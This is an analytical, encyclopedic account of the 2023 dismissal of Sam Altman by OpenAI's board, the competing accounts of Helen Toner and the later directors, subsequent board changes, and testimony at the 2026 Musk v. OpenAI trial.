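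Many chief executives would want to remove a director who did that, and Altman may have had a respectable case for replacing Toner. She objected to his method. She said that after the paper came out, he "started lying to other board members" to try to force her out. The New York Times had earlier reported, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley, when they asked her, said this was "absolutely false". The Journal gave a milder version, in which the directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with a misleading perception of what another thought.

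Altman might have lied about McCauley's opinion, or a listener might have read too much into a vague remark. *An evaluation* points out that only Toner had made the accusation under her own name, that the newspapers' anonymous sources could have been Toner and McCauley, and that nobody had published the directors' notes. It suggests that the public evidence leaned against an egregious attempt to mislead, partly because Nadella and the new directors, who presumably knew more, continued to support Altman. That is a weak reason, since they could have wanted to keep him even if he had lied about McCauley.

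If Altman did lie, it was a serious matter for the board, because without Toner, he, Brockman and Sutskever would have outnumbered the two remaining outside directors until someone replaced her.

Toner dated the episode to late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Her timing contradicts some press accounts, which had implied that the dismissal began as a quarrel over her paper. But it also implies that the directors who compared notes already distrusted Altman and may have been quick to conclude that he had lied.

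### The executives' complaints

According to Toner, two executives told the directors much worse that October. The executives said they could not trust Altman and described a toxic atmosphere, using the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence, and saw no point in giving him feedback because they believed he would not change. They also sent the directors screenshots and other documents. Toner complained that both had since tried to minimise what they had said.

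She did not name them, but the Times had reported that Murati and Sutskever raised concerns about Altman, and lawyers for both had issued denials that were narrower than they sounded. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board in an effort to get Altman fired, or had supported its decision. Murati told staff that she had given individual directors feedback about him when they asked, and that he already knew everything she had told them. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false", but Sutskever had compiled a memo on Altman's conduct and voted to dismiss him.

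According to *An evaluation*, either Toner or Murati was not being candid, or Toner had some other executive in mind. But Murati could have told directors that Altman was the wrong leader without wanting them to dismiss him a few weeks later. How damning her words were remains in dispute. The screenshots might have settled that, but Toner did not release them.

Taylor and Summers answered these charges from their own experience, writing that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and always collegial towards the other managers. They also noted that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. They had overseen the WilmerHale review, so they had access to far more evidence than their readers did.

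Even so, their experience is weak evidence about the years Toner was describing. Altman had just briefly lost his job for a lack of candour, and lawyers were investigating him for about half of those six months, so he had an unusually strong reason to keep his directors informed. Directors also have trouble noticing what a chief executive leaves out, and by Toner's account the prior board took years to reach its conclusion. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, supported her general picture. He wrote under his own name that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions", though he was not describing Altman's dealings with the board.

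### The secrecy and the staff revolt

WilmerHale had criticized the directors for acting without notice to key stakeholders and without hearing Altman's side. Toner said they did this because, as soon as Altman had "any inkling" of their plans, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could vote. The directors therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers.

The fear was reasonable, given how quickly Altman and his allies organised once they knew. It explains the directors' silence before 17 November much better than their silence afterwards, when they no longer needed secrecy and staff were demanding reasons. "You have never provided any written evidence", the employees complained in their open letter. The directors had discussed the dismissal for weeks and, if Toner is right, held screenshots from two executives. She did not explain on the podcast why they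 published nothing. In The Economist, Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI for giving "few specifics" about WilmerHale's conclusions and withholding "the investigation report", a complaint that their own critics had made about them in November. Theuse of "the investigation report" suggests that they believed a written report existed, but they were witnesses in the review and may have assumed it. The journalist Kara Swisher had been harsher about the prior board, calling it "a clod of a board", as Marcus quotes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

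Taylor treated the staff's demand for Altman's return as a vote of confidence. Toner thought employees had faced a false choice. Early on, she said, people inside the company heard that either Altman would come back at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or OpenAI would be destroyed. By her account, many supported his return because they were about to make money from a share sale, or because they loved their team and wanted to keep their jobs. Others, she said, had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what he would do to them if they didn't support him and he returned.

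These motives are plausible, and a signature given under threat of the company's collapse is poor evidence that the signer trusted Altman. But Toner could not show how many people signed for each reason, and some surely signed because they thought he was a good chief executive. Reporting that same month gave some support to the claim that employees were afraid. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about this and was embarrassed, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The agreements applied to people who were leaving, so they do not explain the letter, but they help explain why few former employees had spoken out.

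Toner also argued that Altman had a history of similar problems, but her evidence for this was weaker. She said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that it had only told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that he had agreed. Some readers thought such an ultimatum came close to a firing. Her other example, that managers at Altman's first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to remove him, came from anonymous sources in the Journal. She had no first-hand knowledge of either case. If she was wrong about Y Combinator, that casts more doubt on what she repeated from the press than on her account of her own board's meetings.

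### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Taylor and Summers relied mainly on WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Marcus called this a straw man. He wrote that the prior board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never said it was acting on an immediate danger, and that Toner's examples were also about trust. Taylor and Summers had quoted what WilmerHale said about safety but left out its finding that trust had broken down, and their article did not include the word "candor".

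Marcus was right about the omission, but the straw man had some basis. Toner and McCauley had defended the dismissal in an article that also warned about departing safety staff, and Kachwala summarised their case as an allegation that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. Marcus noted that OpenAI had not said the problem was all in the directors' heads, and inferred that Altman must have done something to damage their trust. That inference also went too far, because OpenAI had not said anything about the cause.

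The finding and Toner's claim about safety processes can both be true. If a bank's directors discover that its chief executive has been giving them wrong figures from its internal risk checks, they might dismiss him without believing that the bank is in trouble, because they can no longer tell whether it is. Toner described the prior board as being in a similar position. Altman was its "main source of information about the company", and directors who could not believe him could not oversee anything, including safety. Marcus concluded that if OpenAI ever builds something dangerous, its board can intervene only if it can rely on what the chief executive tells it.

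This reconciliation works only if "concerns regarding product safety" is read narrowly, as a belief that some product was unsafe, because a director who cannot tell whether safety checks are working is also worried about safety in some sense. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's definition of the phrase. The lawyers may instead have heard the complaint about safety processes and decided that it had little influence on the vote. In that case, Toner emphasized it more in May than the directors had in November, and the two accounts do conflict.

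The two sides also conflict over whether Altman misled anyone. Toner provided no documents to support her claims, and Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims as a whole without showing which were false. D'Angelo, who was still on the board, could have helped settle this. He was one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, and Toner said that all four had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". He did not co-sign Taylor and Summers's article, and *An evaluation* found no public objection from him to Toner's account. But in March he had joined the unanimous decision to keep Altman.

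## Later board changes and testimony under oath (May 2024 to 2026)

On 28 May 2024, the day Toner's podcast interview came out, the board formed the new safety committee that Taylor and Summers mentioned in their reply to the former directors. Taylor chaired the Safety and Security Committee, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as its other members, and it had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). None of the four was a specialist in AI safety, and Altman would help judge practices he was responsible for.

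The board dealt with both problems within four months. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety, joined the board and the committee in August. On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that he would chair the committee and that it would become an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported. The committee could also delay a model's release until OpenAI had addressed its concerns. Toner had complained that the prior board could not trust what Altman said about safety processes. Directors could now examine those processes without him present, though they still relied on his staff for information.

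### Who joined and who left

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joins the board |
| July 2024 | Microsoft gives up its non-voting observer seat |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joins |
| 2025 | Fidji Simo leaves the board to run OpenAI's product business |
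| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run a Brazilian digital bank and the American bank BNY, join |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joins |

Microsoft held its observer seat for about eight months. It said the new board's progress had made the seat unnecessary, but competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining its ties to OpenAI at the time. Simo went from supervising Altman as an outside director to working for him. She gave up the executive post in July 2026 because of a chronic illness, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026).

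Summers resigned after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a matter unconnected with OpenAI. His departure left Taylor as the only member of the Special Committee still on the board. OpenAI has mentioned WilmerHale briefing only that committee, so Taylor may be the only current director who heard the firm's conclusions directly from its lawyers. Inside Philanthropy (2026) noted that D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman who is still on the board.

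The restructuring of 28 October 2025 created a second board alongside the nonprofit's. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. On paper, the Foundation therefore kept the power that the prior board had used in 2023.

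In practice, almost the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance". At first Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote on the Group's board, which he attends as an observer. OpenAI promised that a second director would take the same position within a year, and Christiano joined on those terms about seven weeks before the deadline. Inside Philanthropy reported that the overlap worries groups that monitor AI companies. The concern is reasonable, because the Foundation's directors are supposed to step in if the company strays from its mission, but most of them would be overruling decisions they had made themselves as directors of the company.

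### Safety experience on the new board

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified about the change of directors, had worried that the new directors lacked safety experience comparable to that of their predecessors. She was right about the boards of November 2023 and March 2024, whose outside members came from technology companies, economics, law and philanthropy.

The later appointments only partly address her point. Two of the six directors who joined after March 2024, Kolter and Christiano, are AI safety researchers. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said it had chosen him for his expertise in safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on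 people's judgements of their answers. The OpenAI Foundation also cited his work testing advanced models for the US government. In his government role, he will now recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI.

The other four have different backgrounds. OpenAI (2024) appointed Nakasone for his knowledge of cybersecurity, which helps to protect models from theft but is of little use for predicting how they will behave. Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince come from finance. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has at least run the kind of internal control that a safety committee oversees. Quartz (2026) connected the two bankers' arrival with OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market listing.

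Christiano's appointment is the strongest evidence against Campbell's criticism, partly because he was not an admirer of OpenAI when he joined. He published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) on 9 September 2026, the day Axios reported the appointment in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In the statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

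Kolter and Christiano probably know more about the technical side of AI safety than Toner or McCauley did, so by late 2026 Campbell's criticism no longer applied to the Foundation's board as a whole. But neither man votes on the company's board, and both arrived after the board's decisions about the dismissal. None of the outside directors was an AI safety researcher when the board endorsed Altman in March 2024, or when Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims that May.

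### Sutskever's memo

Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, but a magistrate judge allowed the lawyers to ask about Altman's dismissal. Several people who had spoken only through lawyers or anonymous sources therefore had to answer questions under oath.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said this had been his view at the time and that he had thought the appropriate response was "Termination". He had written a similar memo about Brockman.

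The independent directors had asked Sutskever for the memo. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if Sutskever had screenshots, though it might have come from all three directors. If his memory is right, D'Angelo, the only outside director who served both before and after the dismissal, helped gather the case against Altman and then voted in March 2024 to keep him.

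Sutskever's lawyer had once called the claim that Sutskever approached the board "categorically false". Toner contradicted that in her video deposition, which Musk's side played to the jury. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge, she said that events began when Sutskever reached out to her and expressed serious concerns about Altman. The two accounts may differ mainly in where they start, since the directors requested the memo only after he had begun talking to them.

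Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner had given almost the same reason on the podcast for keeping the plan secret. Sutskever's testimony shows that she had not invented the explanation afterwards to excuse a poor procedure, though it doesn't prove that Altman would have acted that way.

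The memo's weak point was its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever checked few of the stories behind them. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about why Brockman had left an earlier employer. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he had not checked it with Brockman, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

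This weakens Toner's claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman. The directors had received the story in a memo whose author had heard it third-hand. Toner may have had other sources, but the memo adds no independent support.

Sutskever told Eddy that he had "fully believed" what Murati gave him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said second-hand knowledge was an invitation to investigate further. But he did not retract the memo, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one of its main incidents, he said no.

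### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

That incident concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB), an internal body that reviews models before release and is separate from the board of directors. Sutskever had put it under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023.

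Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB, and that this was wrong. Her testimony is much better evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's statement first-hand. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He conceded that he had only thought he knew whether Altman opposed a review.

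Altman's statement about the exemption was a lie only if Kwon had not given the exemption and Altman knew that. Altman could instead have misread a conversation about which models needed review. He denied intent when he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board". That does not rule out that he told people things that were untrue, and it does not explain why he would have been mistaken about the exemption.

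Murati's account comes closer than any other testimony to supporting Toner's most serious claim, that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". But it describes a false statement to an executive, who then passed it on, whereas Toner's claim was about what Altman told the board. Someone who misinforms a colleague about a safety review might well misinform directors too, but one such incident does not establish that Altman misinformed the board several times. Toner said in her deposition that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which is a criticism of the reviews and not evidence about Altman's honesty.

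The heading Sutskever chose also helps clarify whether the dismissal was about safety. He had presented a complaint about a safety review to the directors as an example of lying, so they could have acted out of distrust even where the subject was safety. On this point, Toner's account and WilmerHale's finding are more compatible than Taylor and Summers allowed.

### Which of Toner's claims gained a second witness

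Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company, which is a more careful charge than deception.

Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, supported her account. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that such a thing could happen "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern she had raised internally about Altman. She cannot have meant everyone, since Altman and Brockman were also directors. Two people who were on the board in November 2022 have testified under oath that the board had no notice, while Altman has said only that he discussed a release plan with the directors.

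Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and that Eddy mocked her for recovering "long-lost memories" after she recalled messages she had earlier said she could not remember. But she had texted Altman her support after his dismissal, so she had not always been hostile to him. Her testimony on ChatGPT is believable mainly because it agrees with Toner's and because OpenAI has never produced a notice to the board.

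Zilis also testified that OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company with no finished product, and that Altman and Brockman had both invested in it. Toner had not mentioned this in May 2024. Zilis said the idea "felt super out of left field" and questioned such a large bet on a speculative technology. Her testimony gave the jury a reason to ask whose interests the deal would serve, but investing in a possible supplier is not misconduct if the board knows about it.

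The testimony gave the most support to the claim about the executives' complaints. Sutskever confirmed the screenshots and identified Murati, whom Toner had not named, as their main source. Murati testified, also by video, that Altman had undermined her ability to do her job and pitted executives against each other. McCauley also testified that executives had concerns and that Altman had lied and resisted oversight.

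These witnesses' accounts are not fully independent. Much of what Sutskever wrote came from Murati, and McCauley and Toner learned much of it from the two executives. On several incidents, all four people's testimony may therefore come from Murati. Her account of working for Altman is firsthand, though, and she said that problems continued after his return. She testified that he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Taylor and Summers wrote in May 2024 that they found him collegial towards his managers, but Murati, who was one of the most senior of them at the time, described a different experience.

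Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than to any single act, as she and the board had done before. A pattern of many small incidents, most of them in other people's messages, is difficult to set out in a press release, which explains why the directors found the decision so hard to defend in public.

Some of Toner's claims still depend largely on her word. Public filings prove that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, but the charge that he hid this from the board rests on her account. The testimony on the attempt to remove her from the board is mixed. Sutskever said he had found her paper on AI companies' safety signals "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, had discussed her possible departure with Altman, and had at one point supported it. Another director had therefore shared both Altman's wish to remove her and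 a reason for it. This does not answer her complaint that Altman misrepresented McCauley's opinion to get his way.

### The procedure, as its participants saw it

Testimony at the trial made the directors' handling of Altman's dismissal look worse. Sutskever, who had voted for it, called the process "rushed" and blamed a board that was "inexperienced" in "board matters". Murati said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about its reasons. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and wanted Altman back. Sutskever and Murati had supplied most of the case against Altman, but both agreed with WilmerHale's criticism of how the directors acted on it.

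Murati could believe without contradiction both that Altman was a bad manager and that removing him overnight, without an explanation the staff could accept, would destroy the company. Her complaints about him are therefore not evidence that she thought the dismissal was right.

Sutskever also confirmed that Toner made a remark that had hurt the directors' standing with employees. At a meeting after Altman's dismissal, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a point about a charity's duties, because the directors owed their loyalty to the mission and the company was only a means to it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but said the answer at that moment was "definitely"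 no. He testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing his OpenAI shares, so Toner's suggestion that money motivated many signers of the staff letter does not seem to apply to him.

Eddy tried to suggest another motive for Toner. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its links to Anthropic's founders. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection. These indirect links are weak evidence that Anthropic, a rival, influenced Toner, and three other directors had voted the same way.

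Zilis said she was troubled that the directors who had voted against Altman had been "expelled". She was more troubled that WilmerHale, the firm OpenAI hired to investigate, had in her view not told the public what really happened. She was not a director during the review and could not say what the lawyers had found. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's pretrial order on the review limited how OpenAI could answer her. No one, including Taylor, made WilmerHale's detailed findings public at the trial.

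### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to choose between these accounts. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also lost his claim against Microsoft.

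OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations because any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which The American Bazaar listed as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. All three dates fall more than a year before Altman's dismissal. Jurors could accept OpenAI's argument without deciding what Altman told his directors in 2023, and the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that they answered only the questions about timing.

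Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal he described would concern whether he sued in time, so winning it would not settle whether Altman had misled the board.
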